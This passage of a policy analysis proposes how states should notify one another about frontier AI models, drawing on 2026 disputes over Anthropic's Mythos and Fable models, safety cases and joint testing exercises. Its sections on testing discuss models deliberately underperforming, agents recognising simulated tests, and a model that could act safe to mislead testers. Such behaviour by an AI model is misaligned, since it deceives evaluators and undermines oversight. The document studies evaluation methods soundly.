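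A country whose hospitals run old, unpatched software is more exposed to an AI-assisted attack than one that updates its systems every week. But the state of origin rarely knows how exposed other countries are, and before training it doesn't know what the model will be able to do either. The rule becomes useful again once tests reveal a specific capability. If tests show that a model can break into a controller that water companies use in five countries, those five are affected states in the ordinary sense.

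The rule would also require governments to notify the targets of their own cyber operations. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers help the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking and electronic spying agency, use the company's Mythos model in cyber operations against adversaries. The targets are the states most likely to suffer harm from that use, and no government will notify them. A treaty would do better to exclude intelligence operations openly than to adopt a rule that its parties will break from the first day.

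### Who learned what in 2026

No international rule required notification about frontier models in 2026, so the year's events show who receives information without such a rule. Most of the disputes were about access to finished models, which is more useful than a notice and riskier to grant. The disputes are therefore indirect evidence about notification, but they show whom the companies and the US government were willing to trust.

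In April, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to Project Glasswing, a group of companies and agencies that used it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model and published its results. According to the summary in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a network, and it succeeded in three of ten attempts. EU authorities had to negotiate for weeks, and Anthropic offered them access only in early June. The EU has far more people and networks to protect than Britain, so exposure to the risk cannot explain why Britain got access first. Britain had an institute that could test the model and a working relationship with the company. Other governments benefited from the tests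 only because the institute chose to publish the results.

The EU lost its new access within days. On 12 June, the Commerce Department issued a directive against foreign access, which led Anthropic to shut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter containing the directive gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the department sent the letter, but the government did not publish it, so outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's account of its terms.

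Britain's institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards alongside the US government in the weeks before the launch, so it was well placed to judge whether the jailbreak mattered. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic later found that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but an allied institute could have checked it in private before anyone shut the models down. Instead, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts made their case in an open letter. On 26 June the US government allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the directive. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access when it sees fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

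At about the time of the directive, G7 leaders had a working lunch in France with the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The three executives called for an American-led coalition with binding safety rules and "structured access" to advanced models, and some participants tried to negotiate a scheme for "trusted partners". Chatham House expects such a scheme to increase other countries' fears of falling behind in cybersecurity. The United Arab Emirates, which is outside the G7, seemed less worried about the scheme itself than about whether it would be included. Its assistant foreign minister for advanced technology, Omran Sharaf, told Axios that trusted and strategic partners should be "included in the process", so that they apply similar controls rather than having controls imposed on them. Nobody had settled who would decide which states counted as trusted, and in June the United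 States had shown that it could decide alone.

The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had not given Britain's institute its Mythos 5.1 model to test before the launch on 1 September, although comparable American organisations had received it. TNW says this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before release. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing that month, but only on the older Mythos 5. In ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a British government spokesperson said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier.

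That month, the White House asked for American agencies to test new models first, which made the one missed model look less like an exception and more like a policy, until the administration reversed it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the exclusion a "worrying precedent" and said that the British institute had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If Brundage is right, the institute lost its place for reasons largely unrelated to its ability to use the information.

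### The cryptography disclosure

The year's last case is closer to real notification, because governments passed on a warning but did not share the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) dates these conversations to the summer and says they stayed secret for months. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly because it feared that China would steal it.

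Caputo, Pantazi and Kay describe the final week in *The world is not ending* (2026). On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, the newer kind designed to withstand quantum computers. On Wednesday, US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption already in use. On Thursday, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was valid and unrelated to Monday's paper. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the centre had heard about it from its American partner through classified channels. When asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, Whitehouse said those questions were "for NSA" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

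On Saturday the two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, identified themselves in a joint statement. They wrote that they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when" (Anthropic, 2026). By then the mixed messages had confused even security experts, and the price of Bitcoin had fallen sharply.

The companies told the US government, which told Britain, and most other countries apparently learned from the news. The date Britain was told is not public. Britain received enough information to confirm the threat and reassure its citizens, but it left the hardest questions to the NSA.

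There was good reason to keep the attack methods secret, since they would help attackers more than defenders. But a ministry in any country could follow the American guidance without knowing how the attack worked. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the guidance told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. Replacing encryption takes years, so a delay of several months set back any country that had barely begun. An earlier announcement might have prompted hostile researchers to look for the same weaknesses, but it is hard to see why vaguer advice, such as a request to start replacing encryption immediately, could not have gone out in the summer.

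The case also shows the problem with relying on the first recipient to inform everyone else. The NSA defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so an unpublished weakness can be useful to it. It also has a key role in the voluntary testing scheme that grew out of the June 2026 executive order. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency wants to see every model. The NSA did warn the public in December, sooner than the companies had expected, but a treaty should not depend on an intelligence agency's willingness to give up an advantage.

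### Comparing the four recipients

| Recipient | Legitimacy | Leak risk | Ability to act | States without AI expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected states | High, if the state of origin can identify them | Low when the finding concerns a few states | Good, because the notice concerns their own systems | Included when exposed, but may need help |
| All states | High | Very high for technical details | Uneven | Informed, but often unable to interpret the notice |
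| Trusted states | Low outside the group | Moderate | Good | Left out |
| International body | High if membership is open | Moderate, with one attractive target for spies | Weak unless it passes the information on | Best served, if the body explains what to do |

The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of recipients. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking a notice, the chance of at least one leak is just under 10% with ten recipients and about 85% with the 192 other members of the UN. The real risk could be higher, because some governments are less careful than others and spies would target the least careful. Anything sent to every state should therefore be harmless if it becomes public.

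A small group keeps secrets better, but its members may have no duty to anyone outside it. After the June directive, European governments also had reason to doubt that membership would last. The main argument for a small group is speed. The German Marshall Fund article rejects the existing multilateral export-control regimes, which decide by consensus and update their lists slowly, in favor of a coalition of countries that control essential parts of the AI supply chain. That criterion makes sense for controlling exports but is a poor way to decide who receives warnings, because a country that makes no chips can still suffer a cyberattack.

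Governments need less AI expertise to act on some notices than on others. Few could judge a developer's forecast of what a planned model will be able to do, but many more could tell banks to install an update if someone identified which one was needed. For countries that lack AI expertise, the best recipient is a body that can read the technical notice and turn it into instructions.

### Which body could do it

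The UN already has two AI bodies, but neither was designed to receive these notifications. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and publish an annual report on the evidence. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The experts have no authority to warn a power company and no secure system for storing confidential plans. The panel could still use older notices, for example to compare what developers predicted with what their models did.

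The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, includes every member state, but an annual meeting cannot handle a notice that needs an answer within weeks. It could review how well a notification system was working and give excluded states a place to complain. Chatham House regards monitoring and information-sharing as unworkable without the United States and its companies, and suggests that other countries use the Dialogue to build regional and middle-power cooperation. Such a coalition could share warnings among its members, but the United States and its companies would still hold most of the information it needs.

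The network of AI safety institutes has the technical skill that the UN bodies lack. It began in November 2024 with ten members, including Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China or India. The institutes already share testing methods, so a notice would reach people who could understand it. However, they depend on companies volunteering their models. According to TNW, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the US government could see a British-led network that relies on early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Most institutes also cannot order anyone to repair a network, so each would need a quick way to reach its own country's cybersecurity and health agencies.

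A new agency could have the right staff, membership and legal powers from the start. In 2023, OpenAI's founders suggested one modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the UN secretary-general supported the idea. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, report that the search for a single institution had faded within a year because the problems were too varied and the politics too difficult. Agencies are also slow to build. President Eisenhower proposed the atomic agency in December 1953, and it came into being in July 1957.

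Receiving and forwarding notices is a much smaller job than inspecting reactors, and a secretariat inside an existing organisation could do it. A secretariat serving the institute network, with membership open to any state that accepts the rules, seems a better starting point than the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications networks. The Union would otherwise be an obvious host, but Klein and Patrick describe its leadership elections as increasingly contentious.

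### The World Health Organization's system

The International Health Regulations (2005) show how such a secretariat might work. They bind 196 states, each of which must name a national contact point that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at any hour. States assess unusual events against four criteria: the effect on public health is serious, the event is unexpected, it could spread abroad, and it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two are met, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notice.

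WHO can keep the information confidential while it checks the facts and offers help. It may then inform other states in certain circumstances, for example if it confirms that the disease has spread across borders or if control measures look likely to fail. WHO can also act on reports from other sources, so a state cannot keep it uninformed simply by staying silent. It can ask the state concerned to verify these reports, and the state must begin to do so within 24 hours.

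An AI secretariat could copy the contact points almost unchanged. In December, a contact point in each country would have known where to send a question and could have received the same message as everyone else on the same day. The power to follow up on outside reports would help when a researcher or company employee raised the alarm before the government did.

The 24-hour deadline suits a stolen or escaped model but makes little sense for a training run planned months ahead. The regulations deal with events that have already begun, so they are a precedent for incident notification but only a loose guide to advance notice. Outbreaks also involve fewer commercial and military secrets than frontier models do.

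The system has failed in ways that an AI version probably would too. WHO asked China about the cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 1 January 2020 and got its answer two days later, well past the deadline. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other countries restricted flights from southern Africa within days. Foreign customers may likewise drop a country's leading AI company if its government reports an escaped model. The regulations also have no penalties for late reports, and membership of WHO is voluntary, so the United States was able to leave in January 2026.

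### A system with tiers

WHO's practice of telling one body first and others when they need to know suggests a way out of the choice between secrecy and fairness. Klein and Patrick make a similar point about AI institutions in general. Some tasks need every country, they argue, while others may only be feasible in a narrow coalition that has the right abilities or can move faster. They do not discuss notification, but applied to it their reasoning leads to something like this:

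| Recipient | What it receives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | Every notice, with a dated record | At once |
| States with a technical institute and secure storage | The early notice and, later, the full assessment | At the same time as the secretariat |
| States that a specific finding exposes | The details they need to protect themselves | As soon as the finding is confirmed |
| Contact points in all participating states | A short description of the danger and what to do | When there is something useful to do, and in any case by a fixed date |

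Most countries would not hear about every planned training run. A health ministry in a small country, for example, can do nothing with the news that a company will start training in March. Leaving countries out still seems unfair, and the secretariat could partly address this by publishing the number of notices each year, so that each country could tell how many it had not received.

The third row keeps the benefit of the old rule. In the water-controller example, the five countries would receive the details even if none had an AI institute, and the secretariat could lend them experts. Without that row, the countries least able to find a flaw themselves would hear of it last.

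In the cryptography case, the United States would have informed the secretariat and the technical group in the summer. All contact points would have received advice to speed up the move to post-quantum encryption, but not the methods or the companies' names. Someone would probably have leaked that advice, and speculation might have begun earlier. But a dated record would have let other states check later whether the US government had shared what it knew in time.

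The outcome then depends on who controls admission to the second tier. If the state of origin does, the tier will in effect be the G7's trusted-partner scheme. It would be better to base admission on published criteria, such as secure storage, a competent institute, and a promise to send the same kind of notice in return. The secretariat could apply these criteria, and a state that wanted to exclude a member would have to give written reasons. The June directive would not have met even this modest requirement, because the letter gave Anthropic no details.

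The United States is unlikely to accept criteria that put China in the same tier as Britain. The United States and China may prefer to notify each other directly, perhaps through the channel they have announced for AI incidents, and a treaty could allow that as long as the secretariat still received a record. The United States might also insist on starting with only its closest allies. If so, the founding agreement should include the duty to warn every state by a fixed date, because allies that already receive the information will have little reason to add that duty later.

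## Deciding what a notification and assessment should contain

A duty that begins before training and continues until deployment needs two documents. A short notice before training gives other governments time to prepare, and a full assessment before deployment gives them something specific to check and, if necessary, object to.

### The notice before training

At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised to assess risks before and during training where appropriate. They also promised to share the details they could not publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) has the most useful list of contents for the notice. It covers eight kinds of information that a company could give before a training run and considers who should see each one.

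| Item | What a recipient can do with it | Who should see it, according to Belfield |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Have testers ready when training ends, and prepare cyber defences and public services | Left open, because rivals could work out release dates |
| Expected compute | See whether the run crosses a threshold | Left open, because it reveals costs |
| Training data | Look for biological sequence data, a sign of possible biological skills, and ask about tampering | Left open, because good data is a commercial advantage |
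| Expected capability | Prepare for particular dangers | Left open, because it tells rivals about performance |
| Monitoring during training | Judge whether the company would notice a surprise | The public, apart from anything that exposes a weakness |
| Location, owner, power source and capacity of the cluster | Make sure no run is secret, and know whom to question | Trusted actors only, if publicity would make an attack likelier |
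| Security measures | See where the company needs help against theft and sabotage | Trusted actors for the details; the public learns only whether security is adequate |
| Evaluators, their resources and their time | Check later whether the company kept its word | The public |

A foreign government is not the kind of trusted actor Belfield mainly had in mind, and it may be planning to break into a data centre that the home government can help guard. A notice to other states should therefore give the cluster's owner, capacity and general region but not its address, and name the security standard the company meets without describing the defences. Belfield doubts that the location can stay secret, since satellites can spot large clusters and their power plants, but satellites can't show which run is taking place inside.

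The list also leaves out the date when the company's staff will start using the model, and an official who can answer questions. Both would be easy to add. Belfield points out that companies already have all the information on the list, because nobody starts such an expensive run without planning it.

A recipient can check several of these items against one another. Belfield expects compute, training time, the amount of data and capability to stand in some proportion. Take the run of 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP from the earlier example, and assume that the notice lists 50,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40% of that speed:

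training time ≈ compute ÷ (chips × speed × share achieved) = 1.8 × 10²⁶ ÷ (50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 9 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 104 days

If the notice gave dates 208 days apart, the company would be either leaving half the cluster idle or planning a run twice as large. Expected capability is harder to check. Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. If so, this run should match one that used three times as much compute with last year's methods. A company that forecast no improvement over a model it trained a year ago with the same compute would need to explain why.

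Consistent figures can still be false. A company that halved both its stated compute and its stated number of chips would pass the check on dates, and only evidence from outside the notice could expose it. Statements about capability are forecasts, which an honest company can get wrong. Penalties should apply to false facts and not to failed predictions, or companies will make their forecasts too vague to be proved wrong.

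### How a safety case works

The assessment before deployment could be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry introduced safety cases in 1965 and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety policies.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote a template for hacking risks, and its main example concerns a danger that crosses borders easily. The claim is that the model can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" in finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer argues for it in steps:

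1. It chooses the easiest routes to serious harm, each with a particular attacker, method and target. If the model can't help with those, it probably can't help with harder ones.
2. It replaces the real attack with practice exercises, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system.
3. It measures how well non-experts and apprentices do on these exercises with only an internet search. Their results determine what score would count as real help.
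4. It tests the model, working alone or with a person, and reports scores below that level.
5. It shows that the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, and that the model was not deliberately underperforming.

The evidence includes test results, expert opinion and independent reviews. The template also lists "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence. One is that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose exercises that the model does badly on. A foreign reviewer should probably read the defeaters first.

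A safety case is valid only under the conditions it describes. Under the template, the developer watches for new kinds of attack, revises the case when the threats change, and keeps a plan for taking the model offline quickly. Goemans and colleagues concede that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a model. A treaty should therefore fix the conditions under which a case lapses, so that the lapse doesn't depend on the company admitting failure. The case might lapse when the developer trains the model further or gives it powerful new tools, when somebody finds a reliable way around the model's safeguards, or after six months.

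The 2024 template relies on the argument that the model is unable to do harm. That argument has become hard to make about hacking, now that Mythos Preview has succeeded in a simulated attack. The developer of a model with that ability would have to argue that safeguards stop a novice from using it, which Goemans and colleagues call a control argument. The reviewer then has to test the safeguards as well as the model.

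### What a foreign reviewer would need

Imagine that the United States sends Kenya a safety case with this claim about critical infrastructure. To test the claim, Kenyan reviewers would need:

- the exact version of the model, with the prompts, tools, computing limits and number of attempts that the testers used;
- the exercises or, if they are too dangerous to send, an account of how experts built and checked them, with harmless examples;
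- the scores of the human non-experts and apprentices, and how the developer recruited them;
- complete records of individual runs, so that the reviewers can tell a model that lacked the skill from one that met a software fault;
- the margin of error on each result;
- access to the model, with and without its safeguards, to try exercises that the developer has never seen.

The margin of error matters most when the model seems safe. If it fails all 20 independent attempts at an exercise, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level, which would be enough for an attacker with time to keep trying.

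ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's AI safety institute, recommends disclosing most of this information, including settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest. It recommends keeping dangerous test questions and methods of defeating safeguards from the public, but letting evaluators send such methods securely to government institutes in the international network. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposed that the British and American institutes share some categories of information, withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

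Access to the model without its safeguards is the hardest item to obtain, because a leak would release the dangerous version. If the developer refused, Kenya could send its exercises to an institute that already had access and ask for the complete records. A small institute might not want to repeat the work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* suggests that Britain rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it can, while keeping the power to act in an emergency. That seems sensible for Kenya too, as long as the assurances cover Kenyan risks.

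Feakins and colleagues discuss a criticism by the researcher Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases harm clear thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case collects evidence throughout development, but accept that a bad one becomes "paper safety", a document that approves a decision somebody has already made. This danger is greater when the document goes to another state, whose reviewers can't question the engineers. A treaty should therefore require the underlying records along with the argument.

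The notified state could also write its own case that the model is dangerous. Researchers have proposed such "risk cases" for AI, but Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered the method and rejected it. A reply between governments can be more modest, since the notified state need only identify the step it disputes in the notifying state's argument and give its evidence.

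### Different scores from the same model

National institutes have already practised testing models together. Their network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that members confirmed the new name and mandate at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025.

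Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first exercise, which the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran in late 2024. All three tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on school mathematics problems. They gave it the same number of worked examples, yet Singapore measured 89.9% correct and the United States 96.4%. The teams compared code and records and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answer from the text differently. After the correction, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%. If a treaty had set a threshold of 90%, the same model would initially have scored below it in Singapore and above it in the United States.

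The institutes deliberately used different prompts for the same reading test. The model scored 73.3 with Britain's prompt, 77.5 with Singapore's and 82.7 with the United States'. The American team had spent more time on its instructions and had asked the model to reason step by step. All three scores are valid because each describes the model under different conditions.

The network's first guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends that testers always grade answers by the same criteria, but it allows them to adapt the prompts when they want to know the most a model can do. For a dangerous ability, the assessment should report the best score the testers could obtain and how they obtained it, since an attacker will not stick to a standard prompt.

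In the second exercise, Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain ran tests in several languages. The full report is *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2025). Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that people fluent in the languages found errors in the automated grading.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, on AI agents, in which the same nine took part. Singapore led tests for fraud and leaks of private information in nine languages. Two models acted as agents, and two others graded them alongside human reviewers. The automated graders disagreed with the humans in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and language, and were usually more lenient. In one task, an agent had to move money from stolen accounts, and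 the automated graders classed the request as harmless.

Britain led the other half of the exercise, on hacking. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on two sets of tasks and changed one setting at a time. Rewording the prompt or removing a single tool made no significant difference. The agents often found a way round the missing tool, for instance by running Python from the command line, so this result does not necessarily contradict the pilot. The choice of tasks mattered most. One model solved about two-thirds of the easier set and a tenth of the harder one, so a developer could make the same model look dangerous or harmless by choosing which set to use.

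A small discrepancy in the published results is a good argument for exchanging full records. The full report finds that Model E did worse when the testers increased the randomness of its answers, while Model F was hardly affected. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a shorter account on the institute's website, reverses the two models. A foreign official who received only the summary could not notice the discrepancy.

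These exercises prepared the institutes better for some parts of the Kenyan review than for others. The network's guide covers automated tests that use existing questions, but not attacks on safeguards, tests of agents or studies of how much a model helps people. Reviewers need all three to check the claim about critical infrastructure. Members plan to pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The United States, home of most frontier developers, took part in the pilot but not in the later exercises.

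### What the tests can miss

A low score may reflect poor testing. In the hacking exercise, the models ran into faults in the test software on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. Seah and colleagues also found that one model had mixed results on 57% of the easier tasks, solving them on some attempts but not others, so a single attempt would have been a poor guide to its ability.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In the fraud exercise, an agent asked to invent an identity and apply for a social security number went ahead, but described the work as a simulation and warned against doing it for real. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven English cases in which agents seemed aware that the setting was simulated. In these cases, the tests may have made the models look worse than they are. A model acting to seem safe could mislead testers in the other direction.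 Goemans and colleagues thought the models of 2024 very unlikely to do this, but a reviewer can't assume the same of today's far more capable ones. Realistic tasks help, as does extra training on the tested skill, which makes ability harder to conceal, but neither is a guarantee.

Even an accurate assessment can omit the risks that matter to another state. American testers might show that a model can't help a novice attack modern American power stations, while Kenyan utilities run older equipment that nobody tested. Language causes a similar gap. The automated graders did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so an assessment that relies on these graders would be least reliable for many of the people furthest from the developer.

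### What environmental assessment could add

Environmental assessment deals with this last problem better than safety cases do. The Espoo Convention requires a description of the environment a project is likely to affect, and gives the public in the affected state a chance to comment. The template by Goemans and colleagues specifies an attacker, a method and a type of target, but not whose power grid is at stake. Judge Donoghue's objection that Costa Rica needed to ask Nicaragua first also applies here. The notice before training is a good time to ask, because the developer still has months to prepare the tests. Recipients could name the equipment, languages and groups they want the later assessment to cover.

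An environmental assessment also considers alternatives, including not building the project where appropriate, whereas a safety case covers only whether one plan is safe enough. Goemans and colleagues leave others to decide what level of risk is acceptable and what benefits might justify it. For a frontier model, the alternatives might include removing certain data before training, delaying release until companies have repaired their software, or giving the model to defenders first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Other states may care more about these choices than about the precise risk of the developer's preferred plan.

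Safety cases are better on monitoring, at least in principle. Under the Espoo Convention, whether anyone studies the effects after construction depends largely on whether the states concerned ask for it, although the International Court of Justice called for continuous monitoring in *Pulp Mills*. Feakins and colleagues expect a safety case to run from the start of development until the system goes out of use. They criticise AI researchers for concentrating on deployment, and point out that an aircraft's safety comes from decisions made throughout its design rather than from getting through tests without a crash.

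Keeping a safety case current is hard, however. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns of an overwhelming volume of operating data and a lack of common standards for handling it. A treaty could reasonably require only an update after each event that makes the case lapse, plus a short report at fixed intervals on misuse and new abilities.

### A model notice

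The following one-page notice uses an invented company and the run from the calculation above.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| State of origin | United States |
| Developer | Example AI, California |
| Dates | Training from 1 March to 13 June 2027; first internal use no earlier than 1 September 2027 |
| Compute | 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP for pre-training; up to 2 × 10²⁵ more for post-training |
| Cluster | 50,000 chips at 10¹⁵ operations a second each; western United States; the developer owns it |
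| Data | 3 × 10¹³ tokens of text and computer code; no biological sequence data |
| Expected capability (forecast) | Better than the developer's current model at finding software flaws; may reach the treaty's threshold for cyberattacks |
| Monitoring | Tests of saved copies every two weeks; the developer pauses the run if a copy reaches a listed threshold |
| Security | RAND Security Level 3, on a scale of 1 to 5; only the home government receives the details |
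| Evaluators | The developer's own team, a government institute and one outside firm, with six weeks of access before internal use |
| Possible harm abroad | Attacks on older industrial equipment; misuse after theft of the weights |
| Alternatives under study | Access for defenders first; release without the strongest hacking tools |
| Request to recipients | By 13 June 2027, name any equipment, languages or groups that the assessment should cover |
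| Next document | Full assessment before first internal use, with the safety case, test records, alternatives and conditions for lapse |
| Contact | A named official whom recipients can reach at any hour |

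## Fitting the procedure to AI release schedules

Example AI's notice gives other governments until the end of training to say what the assessment should cover. That is little time for an environmental ministry, even though it is long by an AI company's standards. The 2001 Articles allow up to six months for a reply, but leading developers now replace their best models in less time than that.

### Release dates and review times

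Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos Preview at the start of April 2026 (Engadget, *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*) and released a public version, Fable 5, on 9 June (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). The *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, 2026) is dated 1 September, and Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A six-month wait starting at Fable 5's launch would last until 9 December, and Anthropic has already replaced that model twice.

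OpenAI's pace has been similar. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which compares models on machine-learning problems, lists o4-mini in April 2025, o3-pro in June, GPT-5 in August and GPT-5.2 in December. The list covers only selected models, so some gaps between releases may have been shorter.

Environmental assessments take far longer. The UN Economic Commission for Europe, which administers the Espoo Convention, asked the parties how long their transboundary cases had lasted. Its *Review of Implementation of the Convention* (2008) gives their answers for 2003 to 2005. The European Commission's *Collection of information and data* (2024) gives average times for all environmental assessments in EU countries, most of them purely domestic.

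| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Usual reply to a first Espoo notice in Germany | 30 days, with a possible extension |
| Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 | 69 days |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 84 days |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Longest reply period under the 2001 Articles | 6 months |
| Transboundary assessment of a power plant renovation, Estonia | 8 months |
| Transboundary assessment of a nuclear power plant, Bulgaria | 15 months |
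| Average assessment in the EU | 20.6 months |
| Transboundary assessments of marine dredging, Britain | 3 years |
| Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline in Finland, from start of assessment to consent | 5 years |

Much of that time goes into preparing documents. The developer of Nord Stream 2 began its Finnish assessment in March 2013 and delivered the report in April 2017, according to *Utlåtande om miljökonsekvensbeskrivningen* (2017), an opinion on the report by the regional authority, Närings-, trafik- och miljöcentralen i Nyland. The authority gave that opinion in less than four months. Finland's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment issued its *Consent to Exploit Finland's Exclusive Economic Zone* (2018) in April 2018.

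A reply within 30 days therefore has decent precedent, although a state's first reply under the Espoo Convention may say little more than whether it wants to take part. Comments on the full assessment take longer. Lithuania reported two months, and Romania six to eight weeks, or six months for a nuclear power plant. Governments can also disagree about how long a step took. Bulgaria counted about two months for the notification stage of its nuclear plant, while Romania, which received the notice, counted four weeks. With short deadlines for AI, governments would have to use the secretariat's dated record of each notice to settle such disagreements.

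The six-month period in the Articles covers only the reply. Consultation has a separate timetable, so the whole procedure could easily take more than six months.

### What changes in six months

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, provide a way to estimate how far AI moves on in that time. They work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and they measure a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. On METR's mostly software tasks, the longest horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, so over six months:

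growth = 2^(6 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 3.2

If the best model at the time of a notice can handle ten-hour tasks, the best one six months later should handle tasks of about 32 hours.

The factor of 3.2 compares the capability of successive models. The model under review keeps the same weights unless the developer trains it further, although better tools and more inference compute can make it somewhat more capable. A slow reply can therefore still be right about that model. But while governments spend half a year studying it, the developer may train and release a more dangerous one.

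The exact factor is uncertain. METR (2026) put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at about seven months, which gives a factor of only 1.8. The WeirdML problems give a doubling time of 4.8 months and a factor of 2.4. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. A 10% error in the 3.6-month doubling time would put the factor between about 2.9 and 3.6. The horizons of individual models are much less certain, so a treaty should not use them as a precise threshold.

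### A calendar for one model

Suppose a company plans a 90-day training run, then 30 days of post-training and tests, then 60 days of internal use before a public release. If training starts on day 0, it ends on day 90, internal use begins on day 120 and the release comes on day 180. The state of origin could notify others 30 days before training, or wait until training is complete. Counting six months as 183 days, the standstill would end as follows:

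| Standstill | Notice 30 days before training | Notice when training is complete |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Day 0, as training starts | Day 120, as internal use starts |
| 90 days | Day 60, during training | Day 180, the planned release date |
| Six months | Day 153, during planned internal use | Day 273, 93 days after the planned release |

If the treaty forbids internal use until the standstill ends, a 30-day wait with late notice would fit inside the testing the company had already planned. A 90-day wait would delay internal use by 60 days, and a six-month wait would delay it by 153 days. The release would be delayed by the same amount if the company kept its 60 days of internal use.

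Early notice causes much less delay, provided the company may train while it waits for a reply. The 30-day and 90-day periods then cause no delay, and the six-month period delays internal use by 33 days. If the treaty forbade training during the standstill, the delays would rise again to 60 days for the 90-day period and 153 days for the six-month period.

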